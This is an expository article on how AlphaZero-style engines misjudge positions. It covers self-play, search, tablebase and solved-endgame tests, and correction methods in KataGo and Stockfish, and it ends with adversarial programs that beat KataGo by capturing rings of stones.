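AlphaGo's policy network began by imitating human experts. AlphaZero starts from random weights and learns only from its own games, with a single network that has two outputs: move probabilities p and a value v. Training repeats four steps:

1. The program plays games against itself, searching before every move.
2. After each game, it stores every position with the exact result z for the side to move (+1 for a win, −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw). It also stores π, the share of visits that the search gave each move.
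3. It adjusts the network to reduce (z − v)² − π·log p, plus a small penalty on large weights. The first term pulls the value toward the result, and the second pulls the move probabilities toward the search's choices.
4. The new network guides the next games.

The network is trained on the results of self-play games, which may differ from the results of perfect play. The squared error is smallest when the network's output v equals the average result, so the network learns how well the program does against itself. If a position is lost but the program, playing the other side, misses the winning reply in three games out of ten, the network learns a 30% chance of winning when the correct chance is zero.

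Kong, Ram and Yu (2026), in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, measured how often a program wins from a losing position in Connect Four, a game for which exact solvers exist. In 60 self-play games by trained programs, the side to move was losing in 814 positions. In 117 of them (14%), that side went on to win because its opponent made a mistake. A training set built from such games would label those positions as wins.

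Self-play can still remove many errors. If the network overrates a sacrifice, the search picks it more often, the program loses, and the position enters the training data as a loss. An underrated line is harder to correct because the search avoids it, so self-play produces less evidence about it. To counter this, AlphaZero adds random noise to the policy network's probabilities at the root during self-play and sometimes plays a move other than the most visited one.

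Self-play corrects an evaluation error only if the relevant line comes up and the program finds the refutation when it plays the other side. In a million self-play games, an error that matters in one game in 1,000 can be corrected about 1,000 times, while one that matters in one game in 10 million will probably not be corrected at all. Opponents later beat Go engines with one such rare pattern, a group of stones that forms a ring.

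Go has far too many positions for a program to store a separate value for each one, so the network has to generalize from the positions it was trained on, and fixing one error can create another. If the program could store a separate value for every position, repeated correction would eventually lead to perfect play.

### When search corrects an error

Suppose a move is worth 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the value network first scores it at 0.70. If the network scores all the later positions correctly, the move's average score falls to 0.52 after 10 visits and 0.502 after 100. If it scores every position the search reaches 0.20 too high, the average stays at 0.70 however long the search runs.

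Between these extremes, the average depends on how many of the visited positions share the error. If half of them do, the average is about 0.60. If the network correctly scores a rival move at 0.55, the engine chooses the wrong move once more than a quarter of the visited positions share the error.

The search also affects that fraction, because it visits some positions more than others. On the engine's turns it favours moves with high scores, so a single overrated continuation can receive most of the visits. On the opponent's turns it favours replies that are bad for the engine, so one correctly scored reply can reveal the error. An overestimate is most likely to persist if the engine can reach an overrated position whatever the opponent does, or if the policy network gives the correct reply too little weight.

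Averaging scores reduces noise much less when their errors are correlated. If each score has an error with a standard deviation of 0.20 and the errors are independent, the average of 100 scores has an error with a standard deviation of 0.02. If each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation is 0.14, and further visits hardly reduce it. Errors in positions reached through the same move are often correlated, because those positions share most of their stones or pieces. KataGo now has methods that correct some of these errors during the search.

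### AlphaGo's fourth game against Lee Sedol

AlphaGo played a five-game match in Seoul in March 2016 against Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players of the previous decade. DeepMind already knew that in about one game in five, AlphaGo misjudged part of the position for tens of moves. The team called these errors delusions, and David Silver, who led the project, predicted that AlphaGo would win 4–1, losing one game because of them.

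AlphaGo won the first three games. DeepMind's chief executive, Hassabis (2016), wrote in *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* that AlphaGo held a strong position for the first half of the fourth. Lee then played move 78, which commentators called brilliant, and AlphaGo replied with a mistake. It resigned after 180 moves.

Hassabis wrote on Twitter that the value network's output was "around 70% at move 79 and then dived on move 87", as quoted in WGBH's *After three losses master go player scores a win against computer* (2016). AlphaGo therefore played several moves with an estimate that was much too high.

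Garlock (2016), in *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa*, reported the next day that Redmond, a professional player who commentated on the match, had gone over the game and become convinced that move 78 didn't work. If Redmond was right, AlphaGo may have been ahead before it replied, and 70% may have been a reasonable estimate at that point. The serious error would then be in its evaluation of the positions after its own move 79.

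Aja Huang of DeepMind discussed the mistake in a talk in June 2016, which Go players summarized in *AlphaGo "Bug" Is Fixed*, a forum thread started by wineandgolover. His slide listed two possible causes. One was a horizon effect, in which the answer lay too deep in the search tree. The other was a weakness of the value network, whose training data of 30 million self-play games included too few similar positions. Both explanations could be right, since a search has to go deep only when the scores at shallower positions are misleading.

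By the time of the talk, a newer version found the correct reply. The forum summary attributes this mostly to more training, which suggests that the networks were at least part of the problem. Fixing one position doesn't show how many similar ones remain, and someone at the talk asked Huang about this. Silver had said after the game that a program that learns for itself "may have holes in its knowledge", and that DeepMind needed strong players to find them (The Korea Times, 2017).

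### Leela Chess Zero against endgame tablebases

Chess endgames with few pieces allow a much larger test, because tablebases give the exact result after every move. Haque ran Leela Chess Zero on six kinds of four-piece ending, using every position whose legal moves led to at least two different results, more than 20 million in total. The engine chose one move in each position, and Haque counted it as a mistake only if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss.

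The test used two networks from the same training run. The weak one came from early in training, and the strong one was the best up to May 2021. Haque also tried the strong network on 830,716 positions from a five-piece ending, king, queen and rook against king and queen. These are the mistakes per million positions:

| Network and endings | No search | 400 visits | 800 visits | 1,600 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
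| Weak, four pieces | 99,930 | 8,333 | 5,605 | 3,877 |
| Strong, four pieces | 2,306 | 35 | 12 | 4 |
| Strong, five pieces | 18,573 | 857 | 516 | 278 |

Search removed nearly all the strong network's mistakes in four-piece endings. Training mattered just as much, since the weak network with 1,600 visits made more mistakes than the strong network did without search. Going from 400 visits to 1,600 cut mistakes by a factor of eight in four-piece endings, but only by a factor of three in five-piece endings.

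Haque also grouped the positions by how far they were from checkmate. Without search, the strong network made mistakes most often at distances that few positions have, even when checkmate was only a few moves away. This fits the idea that a network learns least about rare positions. However, Haque counted positions in the tablebases and didn't measure how often the training games had reached them.

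The search easily corrected most of the policy network's mistakes. In one ending with a queen on each side, the policy network gave a probability of 10.7% to a queen move that draws and 9.7% to one that wins. The value network scored the winning move at 0.35 and the drawing move at 0.01, where 1 is a certain win and 0 is a draw. After a few visits, the search favored the winning move.

In another queen ending, the policy network gave the winning king move a slightly higher probability than a drawing one (7.3% to 7.0%), but the value network scored the drawing move slightly higher (0.28 to 0.27). The positions after the drawing move also scored better at first, so a 400-visit search switched to it. Scores deeper in the tree were more accurate, and searches of 800 and 1,600 visits switched back to the winning move.

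Sometimes the search must go much deeper to reach positions that the value network scores correctly. In an ending with a pawn on each side, the policy network again ranked the winning pawn advance first, but every search of up to 1,600 visits chose a king move that draws. In the winning line, both pawns promote, and on the 15th ply White checks the black king along the first rank, with the black queen behind it, and wins the queen. The value network scored early positions in this line close to a draw and gave scores above 0.99 only after the check. The search began to reach those positions at about 2,200 visits and chose the pawn move from 2,700. This is much like Berliner's horizon effect, with a neural network's scores missing the threat.

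Haque lists 19 four-piece positions in which the policy network was right and the searches of 400, 800 and 1,600 visits were all wrong. These are about one in a million positions, but about a fifth of the 89 mistakes that remained at 1,600 visits. The five-piece sample had 27 such positions. In one of them, the search chose a winning move for its first 36 visits, then preferred drawing moves until it had made 80,187 visits. Haque compares this to the search pathology that Nau studied, although it happened in a single position.

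A long win isn't always difficult. The deepest win in the five-piece tablebase takes 131 plies, but Leela chose a winning move in that position from the start, without searching to the end, because the value network already gave that move the highest score.

### KataGo in solved Go endgames

Go has no tablebases for the full board, but a program can solve some endgames exactly if safe stones divide the board into separate areas. In *Analysing KataGo*, Husna and Müller (2025) started with 22 problems from a book on the mathematics of Go endgames. White moves first in each and wins by half a point with perfect play, so one slightly inferior move can lose the game.

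They modified the problems so that the solver could separate the areas. Playing some of these out perfectly gave them 126 more test positions, and simpler versions of one large problem, C.11, gave them another 371. These are the average success rates of a strong KataGo network over five runs:

| Test set | Positions | Network alone | With 100 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original problems | 22 | 58.2% | 73.6% |
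| Modified problems | 22 | 61.8% | 77.3% |
| Positions from perfect games | 126 | 94.3% | 98.3% |
| Simpler versions of C.11 | 371 | 99.6% | 99.7% |

The last two sets are easier because many of their positions have 4 to 10 winning moves, while the original problems have only one or two.

Husna and Müller then doubled the number of visits ten times, up to 102,400. The success rate of a much weaker network rose steadily on the three harder sets, reaching about 60% on the original and modified problems. The strong network's rate rose at first and then fell. Each set has only 22 problems, so one changed answer moves the rate by 4.5 percentage points, and the fall may come from a few positions. Still, the result shows that extra visits can fail to help even a superhuman engine.

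In one modified problem, KataGo switched to a winning move after 1,600 visits, then to a losing move when it searched longer. It also estimated high chances of winning after the losing moves, so the search had little basis for choosing between winning and losing moves. In problem C.3, which has only one winning move, KataGo spent nearly all visits after the first 25,600 on a losing move. Its estimated chances of winning stayed below 40% for every move, including the one that guarantees a win.

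To test whether such mistakes lose games, Husna and Müller had KataGo, using 500 visits per move, play against the exact solver. KataGo kept the win in 90.8% of the games that started from the perfect-game positions and in all the games from the simpler versions of C.11. Winning a game is harder than choosing one winning move because KataGo has to keep finding winning moves until the end. If it had a 98.3% chance of choosing correctly each time, it would choose correctly six times in a row about 90% of the time.

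Many of KataGo's mistakes occurred in endgames with several long corridors of similar value. KataGo often took a simple capture that was worth slightly less than the best move. Such differences rarely decide an ordinary game, but half a point decides the result in these problems.

### When the policy and the value disagree

AlphaZero's training objective does not require its policy and value outputs to agree. Grupen and colleagues looked for contradictions between them in tic-tac-toe, a game small enough that every legal position can be checked. For each of five random seeds, they trained AlphaZero on 500,000 games and tested it in 1,000 matches against a perfect opponent. It quickly learned to play optimally, but many of its value estimates were wrong.

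The squared difference between the network's value and the exact value, which can be at most 4, exceeded 3 in about 4% of all positions. In those positions, the network confidently predicted a loss when the position was won, or the reverse. The errors were largest in positions that occurred rarely or never in training. In some of these, the policy network chose the winning move while the value network predicted a loss. AlphaZero could play perfectly because its own games didn't lead to the positions where these errors mattered, or because the search compensated for them.

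For larger games, the researchers looked for unusual positions by having AlphaZero play 100,000 games against itself and forcing it to choose the move that its search ranked lowest. They collected 52,768 endgame positions in Connect Four and 10,241 in tic-tac-toe on a 4×4 board, all with a squared error above 1. Three separately trained networks all misjudged the 4×4 positions, so the errors were not specific to a single training run.

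To reduce these errors, Grupen and colleagues changed the training in two ways. The program sometimes chose its move from the value network's scores alone, which led to games that ordinary self-play would not have produced. It also trained on rotated, reflected or colour-swapped copies of positions, picking the copy whose value differed most from the original's. The average squared error on the collected positions fell from 2.36 to 1.29 in Connect Four and from 2.63 to 1.20 on the 4×4 board.

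Their measure of disagreement is harder to interpret. It compares the policy's move probabilities with probabilities calculated from the values of the resulting positions, but the formula for the second set never strongly favors one move. With one winning move, six losing moves and perfect values, the formula gives the winning move only 55%. A policy that correctly gives that move 100% would get a disagreement score of 0.59, even though the policy and the values are both right. AlphaZero's average in the collected Connect Four positions was 0.975, so the measure may overstate the conflict. The value errors don't have this problem, because the researchers checked them against exact results.

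### Chomp and Connect Four

Kong and colleagues asked whether AlphaZero's moves match perfect play over whole games. They used Connect Four and Chomp. In Chomp, players take turns choosing a square on a grid and removing it along with everything below it and to its right. Whoever takes the top-left square loses.

On a square Chomp board, the first player can win by taking the square diagonally next to the top-left corner, which leaves two arms of equal length, and then copying each of the opponent's moves in the opposite arm. AlphaZero found this method on 9×9 and 10×10 boards. Non-square boards have no such simple method, and AlphaZero chose a wrong opening move in every test game on them.

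Kong and colleagues also trained a version with help from the solver. It had an extra term in its training formula that rewarded the policy network for matching the solver's best moves, while the search and the value network's training targets stayed the same. For each game and version, they checked 60 self-play games from three training runs:

| Game | Standard: moves matching the solver | Standard: perfect games | With solver's help: moves matching | With solver's help: perfect games |
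|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | 78.5% | 0 of 60 | 84.9% | 0 of 60 |
| Chomp, 9×10 | 60.9% | 0 of 60 | 94.8% | 34 of 60 |
| Chomp, 10×11 | 47.4% | 0 of 60 | 100% | 60 of 60 |

The Connect Four figures come from a stricter test than Haque's. The solver ranks faster wins and slower losses higher, so a winning move counts as a mismatch if another move wins faster. But some mismatches were real mistakes. In one published game, AlphaZero opened in a column that loses against perfect play, although the centre column wins.

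The programs also had little training, about 14,000 games for Connect Four and 7,000 for each Chomp board. Grupen and colleagues used 7.5 million games for Connect Four, and their AlphaZero learned to get the right result as first player. Short training may therefore explain some of the mistakes that Kong and colleagues found, but their tests can't distinguish its effects from a limit of the method.

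In Chomp, the standard program made most of its mistakes early in the game and played correctly once the board was small. Self-play labels are more reliable near the end of the game, when few moves remain before the result, but the program has to learn the value of an opening move from games that contain many later mistakes.

The solver-trained program played perfectly in its usual games on the 10×11 board, but when Kong and colleagues started it from positions reached by random moves, it chose a winning move in only 29 of 35. They suggest that a program that always plays well from the normal start may never reach such positions, and so may not learn how to play them.

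## Engines that estimate their own evaluation errors, 2020–2026

In every search, an engine scores a position without looking ahead, then scores it again after searching the moves that follow. The two scores often differ, and the difference is evidence of error in the first score. Since 2020, Go and chess engines have used these differences to adjust later scores, decide which scores to trust and choose positions for further training. David Wu, who created KataGo, describes several of these methods in *Other Methods Implemented in KataGo*, a document in the program's repository.

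### Errors that recur across the tree

A value network may overrate a particular sequence of Go moves every time it comes up. The search meets that sequence in many branches, and in each one it spends visits finding out that the result is bad. With subtree value bias correction, which Wu developed in late 2020, KataGo applies what it finds in one branch to the others:

1. For each position it has searched below, KataGo calculates the observed error. This is the network's score minus the average score of the visits below the position.
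2. It groups positions in which the same player moved last, the last two moves were on the same points and the 5×5 area around the last move looks the same. The stones there that the opponent could capture next turn must also match, as must any point where the rules forbid an immediate recapture.
3. It averages the observed errors in each group, weighting each error by the number of visits below the position raised to the power 0.8.
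4. It subtracts 0.35 times that average from the network's score for positions in the group, including new leaves.

Suppose the search has met a sequence twice, with scores on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Branch | Network's score | Average below | Visits below | Observed error | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.70 | 0.40 | 100 | 0.30 | 39.8 |
| Second | 0.60 | 0.50 | 10 | 0.10 | 6.3 |

The weighted average error is 0.27. If the sequence comes up in a third branch and the network scores it at 0.65, KataGo subtracts 0.35 × 0.27 and uses 0.55. A rival move at 0.60 now ranks higher, although KataGo has not searched the third branch any further.

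Wu found that his method gained 30 to 60 Elo points. Older Go programs had also reused results from similar moves elsewhere in the tree, but mostly to estimate how good a move was. Those methods stopped helping once neural networks could evaluate the whole board. Wu suggests that his method still works because it estimates only the network's error. Stones elsewhere on the board may make one position much better for Black than another, and the network can account for that difference and still make the same error about the local sequence in both.

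The method relies on deeper scores being more accurate than shallow ones. If the network scores every position in a line 0.20 too high, the observed error is zero and the method makes no correction.

Grouping can also put unrelated positions together. A pass places no stone, so there is no local pattern to compare, and in October 2025 KataGo version 1.16.4 stopped applying the correction after passes. The same release added an experimental cache, off by default, for people who analyse games. With it on, if the user steps forward through a line until KataGo finds a move it had missed, then steps back, the search is much more likely to find that move from the earlier position.

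### Giving doubtful scores less weight

Smith and Winkler's remedy for the optimizer's curse requires an estimate of how unreliable each score is. KataGo's network has produced such an estimate since version 1.9.0, released in June 2021.

During self-play, KataGo records the score its search gives the position on each turn. Its network learns to predict an average of these scores over roughly the next six turns, with later turns counting for less, and also the squared error of that prediction. When searching, KataGo weights each visit roughly in inverse proportion to the predicted error, up to a maximum weight.

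For example, a search may have evaluated three positions that follow a move. The network scores one at 0.80 with an expected error of 0.20, and the others at 0.50 and 0.52 with expected errors of 0.05. A plain average gives 0.61, but the weighted average is 0.54. Visits with uncertain evaluations also count as less than a full visit in the move-selection rule, so the exploration bonus shrinks more slowly and the search visits that move more often.

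Wu checked the predicted errors by hand and found almost exactly the pattern he had hoped for. The predictions are low in calm openings where many moves are reasonable, rise sharply when a fight starts, and fall once it is settled.

Smith and Winkler recommend pulling doubtful scores toward a prior expectation, but the method does not do this. If every position after a move is equally doubtful and equally overrated, the average stays too high. The network also learns to predict how much its score will differ from the search's score a few turns later, which may not match how much it differs from the exact result. AlphaGo's delusions lasted for tens of moves, and a network trained this way could predict a small error for much of that time.

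Version 1.9.0 also changed how KataGo sets the exploration constant C in PUCT. If all the differences between the moves' average scores doubled, C would have to double too for the search to behave the same way. Those differences vary greatly between positions, so no single constant suits every position. KataGo now tracks how much the scores below each position vary and sets C roughly in proportion to their standard deviation. The search explores more when the scores vary widely, because a move that looks bad after a few visits is then more likely to turn out well. When the scores hardly vary, it concentrates on the small differences between the best moves.

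Together, the two changes made KataGo about 75 Elo points stronger than the previous release. Choosing a better constant would have gained about 25 of those points, so a fairer estimate of the improvement from the two methods is 50. Wu doesn't report each method's gain separately. *Variance-Aware Prior-Based Tree Policies for Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Weichart, 2025) also adds variance to selection rules that use a policy network.

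### The optimistic policy

In June 2023 KataGo added a second policy output, the optimistic policy. It learns from the same search results as the ordinary policy, but training gives most weight to positions where the next few turns went much better for the side to move than the network had predicted. The weight is

σ(3(z₁ − 1.5)) + σ(3(z₂ − 1.5)), up to a maximum of 1,

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Here z₁ is the surprise in the chance of winning, divided by the error that the network expected, and z₂ is the same for the score in points. If both predictions were exactly right, the position gets a weight of 0.02. If both surprises were 1.5 times the expected error, it gets the full weight.

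In games, KataGo uses the optimistic policy for both sides. This changes which moves the search tries first and leaves the value network's scores as they were. The gain is about 40 to 90 Elo points, depending on other settings. Wu writes that the exact reason is unknown and offers three possibilities:

- An unexpectedly good result often comes from a tactic that the network missed. The optimistic policy may be better at suggesting moves that lead to such tactics, which the search can then check.
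- The optimistic policy may suggest fewer pointless delaying moves. Wu notes that AlphaZero-style programs still play the kind of moves that Berliner described, and that their policy networks even learn them in self-play. Players make these moves mostly when they are about to lose, so they are rarer in positions that are about to turn out well.
- In a real game, the best answer to a strong threat is often to concede a little at once. But to find out whether the threat works, the search has to examine the toughest resistance. The ordinary policy may suggest the concession too early, while the optimistic policy suggests moves for each side as if that side were about to succeed.

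As of June 2023, KataGo did not use the optimistic policy in self-play. Wu was unsure what would happen if a network trained repeatedly on games shaped by such a biased policy.

### Correction history in Stockfish

Stockfish learns from the same kind of difference in an alpha-beta search. Its programmers took the idea, called correction history, from the chess engine Caissa. The first version, described in Next Chess Move's *Introduce static evaluation correction history*, groups positions by pawn structure. Pawns move slowly and never backward, so the same structure recurs many times in a search.

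After searching a position, Stockfish compares the result with the static score, the evaluation function's score before any search. It records the difference for that pawn structure, giving more weight to deeper searches, and uses the record to adjust the static scores of other positions with the same structure. It leaves out results where the best move was a capture, probably because the difference then depends more on the capture than on the pawns. The first version could change a score by at most 32 internal units, a small fraction of a pawn.

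Stockfish's programmers have since changed the groups. Xu (2024), in *Dev Builds » 20240917-1901*, added separate records for major pieces (queens and rooks), for minor pieces (bishops and knights) and for everything except pawns, an idea from the engine Sirius. Four months later, Novák (2025), in *Dev Builds » 20250126-2141*, removed the major-piece record and gave the others slightly more weight, and the engine passed tests for a loss of strength. In August 2026, Paprzycki (2026), in *Dev Builds » 20260810-1301*, sped up access to the records, which by then included some based on recent moves, similar to KataGo's groups.

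Large corrections also show that the static score is unreliable. Stockfish normally stops searching a position when its static score is well above the level at which the opponent would avoid the position. Monroe (2025) widened the required margin where corrections are large (*Dev Builds » 20250105-2346*). FauziAkram (2025) made the engine treat upward and downward corrections differently (*Dev Builds » 20251005-0725*).

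The gains below follow from the wins and losses in each test against the version without the change:

| Change | Elo gain, fast games | Elo gain, slower games | Games in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First correction history | 1.2 | 1.6 | 226,094 |
| More cautious pruning | 0.7 | 1.4 | 671,498 |
| Upward and downward corrections treated differently | 1.1 | 1.1 | 408,418 |

These tests stop once the evidence is strong enough, which is more likely during a lucky run, so the true gains are probably a little smaller than the measured ones. The gains are also hard to compare with KataGo's because about half of the games in the first test were draws, which limits how far a better engine can outscore a weaker one.

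Sharing the records between processors helped much more. A large machine runs many copies of the search at once. Each copy used to learn only from the positions it had searched itself, but the change in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20251223-2042* (2025) lets the copies use each other's corrections. The test results correspond to gains of about 5 Elo points with 64 copies and 11 with 256, although the two tests used different time limits.

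Correction history probably helps Stockfish 18 evaluate fortresses because the pawns in many of them are blocked. When the search scores some positions below their static scores, the correction lowers the static scores of other positions with the same pawn structure. This works only if the search reaches a lower score in at least some of those positions.

### Choosing a move by its lower bound

An engine can also allow for uncertainty when it picks the move to play. Instead of playing the move with the most visits, KataGo can compare moves by a lower confidence bound, a cautious estimate of each move's value:

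Q − k × s / √n

where Q is the move's average score, s is the standard deviation of its scores, n is its number of visits and k sets the degree of caution.

Suppose move A averages 0.55 after 400 visits, and move B averages 0.60 after only 40. With s at 0.25 and k at 3, the lower bounds are 0.51 for A and 0.48 for B, so the engine plays A. If B still averages 0.60 after 200 visits, its bound rises to 0.55 and the engine plays B. In both cases, an engine that chose by visits would play A, and one that chose by average would play B.

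A program can use similar bounds to determine when to stop searching a move. Tsan-sheng Hsu's lecture slides *Monte-Carlo Game Tree Search* (2025) describe a rule that drops a move if its upper bound is below another move's lower bound. The rule applies only when the standard deviations of both moves are small enough.

A lower bound reduces the optimizer's curse when a move looks good because of a few lucky visits. It helps much less when the visits share an error, because the formula treats them as independent and so understates the uncertainty.

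### Training on surprising positions

None of these methods changes the network itself, so it makes the same errors in the next game. To remove these errors, developers have to train the network further on the positions it misjudges.

Since its 2020 training run, KataGo has repeated positions in its training data more often when the search disagreed more with the policy network. It divides half of each game's training weight equally among all fully searched positions and the other half in proportion to the disagreement. If a game has four such positions with disagreements of 0, 0, 0.1 and 0.3, their weights are 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 2. Wu considers this one of the larger improvements in that run.

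This helps only if the search tries the surprising move. In three of KataGo's blind spots, the policy network gave the correct moves probabilities of 0.008%, 0.03% and 0.11%. Each was still higher than the probability of almost any arbitrary move. KataGo therefore directs half of the random noise in self-play toward moves that the policy network rates above most others, even if their probabilities are very low. Wu had not tested the benefit in controlled runs.

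Another way is to start new self-play games from doubtful positions. In *Uncertainty-Guided Exploration for Efficient AlphaZero Training*, Cheng, Tsai and colleagues (2025) looked for positions where the result often changes when the program replays the game from that point. If one side wins a share p of these games, two independent games have different results with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 50% when the sides win equally often and 18% when one side wins 90% of the time.

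The program plays on from the most uncertain positions with moves that its search ranked just below the best. In Cheng and colleagues' data, when a deeper search changed the best move, 79% of the new choices came from the top three runners-up. The program also combines the results of these games, so a position's training label depends less on one lucky win. Ten variations per game worked best. Sample efficiency, or how much the program learns from a given amount of data, improved by 58.5% early in training on a 9×9 board and by 47.3% late in training on 19×19.

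If the program overlooks the same refutation in every game, the result never changes, and the measure wrongly shows the position as certain.

In *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero*, Tsai, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead looked for positions where the program's scores were far from the result of the game. They measured this as regret, the average squared difference between score and result from that position to the end of the game. An extra network output ranks positions by expected regret, including positions that the search examined but the game never reached. The program stores the positions with the highest expected regret and starts half of its games from them.

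Across 9×9 Go, 10×10 Othello and 11×11 Hex, this version averaged 77 Elo points more than ordinary AlphaZero training and 89 more than a method that picks its restart positions at random. The new method was also used to continue training a strong 9×9 Go network that already won 69.3% of its games against a KataGo network of the same size. This raised its win rate to 78.2%, while further ordinary training raised it to only 70.2%.

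The average regret of the stored Go positions fell from 0.655 when they entered the store to 0.296 when they left. Part of that fall would probably have happened without any learning, because positions enter the store when their measured regret is unusually high, and a second measurement tends to be lower. For the same reason, the option with the highest estimate tends to be overestimated. The higher win rate against KataGo is better evidence that the training corrected real mistakes.

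*Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (Braun, 2026) combined two ways of using disagreement between the search and the network. About half of the self-play games began from stored positions, mostly ones where the search had greatly changed the network's value estimate. When training on past positions, the program sampled 70% of them with a preference for those where the search had disagreed with the policy. It sampled the other 30% uniformly, because a large disagreement can also come from search noise or outdated data. After 2.5 days of training on eight GPUs, the program reached an estimated 3,251 Elo with 100,000 visits per move, but Braun did not measure how much these sampling choices contributed.

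Self-play from stored positions can still miss errors that the program's own games and searches never reveal, so developers have also trained Go engines against attackers.

### Positions chosen by people

People can supply positions that self-play would almost never produce. Problem 120 in *Igo Hatsuyoron*, a Japanese collection from 1713, is often called the hardest Go problem ever composed. Its shapes are unusual, and an early choice in its large fights can matter 100 moves later. Go engines almost completely failed at it. In 2019 Wu trained KataGo on the problem for a week with 28 GPUs, as he described on the blog of his employer, the trading firm Jane Street.

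About 70% of the self-play games started from the problem or from variations in earlier solutions, and the rest were ordinary games. KataGo did not receive the moves or evaluations that people believed were correct. Wu set komi, the points White receives for moving second, to KataGo's current estimate of a fair value, so that a one-point mistake could decide the game.

KataGo found one of the strangest moves in the human solution only in the last few days. It also found new moves on the main line. Black won by 3 points in the best known human line, but White won by 1 or 2 in KataGo's. Early human analysis seemed to support the new moves. KataGo still gave some scores that were far too high or too low, and in some lines it needed tens of thousands of visits to settle on what seemed to be the right move. According to KataGo's *Extra Networks*, a volunteer later trained a larger network on the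 same problem for close to a year.

KataGo's developers applied the idea more broadly in a network for the 9×9 board, released in October 2023. They trained it for several months on games starting from many kinds of positions, including large trees of positions that the main networks had badly misjudged and blind spots identified by hand. KataGo's *Finetuned 9x9 Neural Net* reports that in some fast tests it was up to 200 Elo points stronger on 9×9 than the main networks. The training also made it worse on 19×19, where its evaluations drifted and it forgot some important opening sequences. Even on 9×9, the developers expected it to have different blind spots and to play a small share of variations worse than the main networks.

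KataGo's developers used this network to build a public book of 9×9 openings. An expanded edition in February 2026 fixed various blind spots and changed the evaluation of some lines from a draw to a win or loss, and others from a win or loss to a draw. KataGo's *9x9 Highlights and Discoveries* warns that the books almost certainly still contain deep misjudgments and asks readers to report any they find.

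## Opponents that lead engines into misjudged positions, 2022–2026

Chess players who knew how alpha-beta programs worked could aim for positions that the programs misjudged. Against a program that searched 10 plies, they usually played quietly for an advantage that would take 12 to 20 plies to appear. They also avoided exchanging pieces, because a simpler position let the program search deeper. Short traps almost never worked, since alpha-beta is very good at finding them.

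This anti-computer play had mixed results. In the 1997 match, Garry Kasparov chose the unusual Mieses Opening to take Deep Blue out of its prepared openings, but similar choices in other games backfired. People stayed ahead of programs longer in Arimaa, a game inspired by Kasparov's defeat and designed to be hard for alpha-beta search, with up to four actions per turn. They lost that lead in 2015 to a program by Wu, who later created KataGo.

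In all these cases, a person first had to work out what the program got wrong. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues instead trained a second program to find KataGo's weaknesses.

### An opponent trained against one network

The researchers could run KataGo's network on any position, but they did not use its weights, and the network stayed fixed during the attack. Their adversary program started from random weights, trained by playing against KataGo rather than itself, and learned only from its own moves. It first faced an early, weak KataGo network. Whenever the adversary won often enough, the researchers switched to a stronger network or let KataGo search more.

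The adversary used Monte Carlo tree search, but on KataGo's turns it took the reply from KataGo's policy network instead of searching for the best reply. Suppose a move loses to one correct answer, but KataGo's network misses that answer 95% of the time. If a win scores +1 and a loss −1, minimax gives the move −1, while the adversary's search gives it 0.95 − 0.05, or +0.90, so the adversary plays it.

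The first adversary exploited the scoring rules. It let KataGo take most of the board but left scattered stones in KataGo's territory. Human players would normally agree to remove such stones before counting, but the computer rules used here leave them on the board, and KataGo gets no points for the area around them. Without search, KataGo passed too early in 247 of 250 games, and the adversary then ended the game by passing too. Just before the end, KataGo's network predicted a win by about 135 points on average, but KataGo lost by about 86.

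This attack stopped working once KataGo searched 32 positions per move. The researchers also blocked it completely with a rule against early passing. They then trained a new adversary against the protected version, using about 14% of the computation that had gone into training KataGo. This one found a much more serious weakness:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
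| No search | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The first two rows are for the version with the passing rule. Removing the rule made little difference, and without it the adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games at 4,096 visits. The last two rows cover only 50 games each, so the drop from 82% to 72% could be chance, but the overall decline is clear.

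Wang and colleagues estimate that this KataGo network is stronger than any human at about 128 visits per move. At 10 million visits, it takes more than an hour per move on a good home computer. The adversary used 600 visits per move, and more visits did not help it.

The adversary is nevertheless a poor Go player. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it by 36.5 and 65.5 points. It also played more than 2,300 games on a public Go server, which ranked it at about 17 kyu, a beginner's level.

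### Capturing a ring of stones

In Go, players take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid. Neighbouring stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. When the opponent fills the last liberty, the whole group comes off the board. A group is safe if it encloses two separate empty areas, called eyes, because the opponent can't fill both at once.

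A cyclic group is a ring of stones that surrounds some enemy stones and connects back to itself. The adversary wins by getting KataGo to build such a ring and then capturing it:

1. The adversary places a small group in one part of the board, where it seems to have no way to survive. KataGo surrounds it, and the surrounding stones form the ring.
2. The adversary gradually surrounds the ring from the outside and cuts it off from KataGo's other stones. KataGo is far ahead and often plays elsewhere.
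3. The adversary fills the ring's remaining liberties and captures it. The stones inside, which had seemed dead, survive.

In a typical game, KataGo used 1,600 visits per move and estimated its chance of winning at above 90% before move 10. The adversary began the inner group on move 20 and the outer encirclement on move 74. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved its ring with a move that even someone who had played for a few months might have found, but it played elsewhere and lost the ring.

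In most such games, KataGo's estimate stays above 99% until shortly before the end. It often collapses only one move before the capture.

People can use the same method. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned it from the adversary's games and won 14 of 15 games against a version of KataGo that was then the strongest bot available on the server. Pelrine also beat KataGo and another engine, Leela Zero, at 100,000 visits per move. Other players have since beaten several more Go programs with cyclic attacks.

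### Why more search often fails

To see how much search KataGo needs, Wang and colleagues took ten games that it had lost to an earlier version of the adversary. In each, Pelrine picked the last position from which KataGo could still have won. The researchers then gave KataGo more visits and recorded the move it ranked first:

| Visits | Positions where KataGo ranked a winning move first |
|---|---|
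| 1,600 | 0 of 10 |
| 5,000 | 2 of 10 |
| 50,000 | 5 of 10 |
| 100,000 | 5 of 10 |
| 250,000 | 7 of 10 |
| 500,000 | 8 of 10 |

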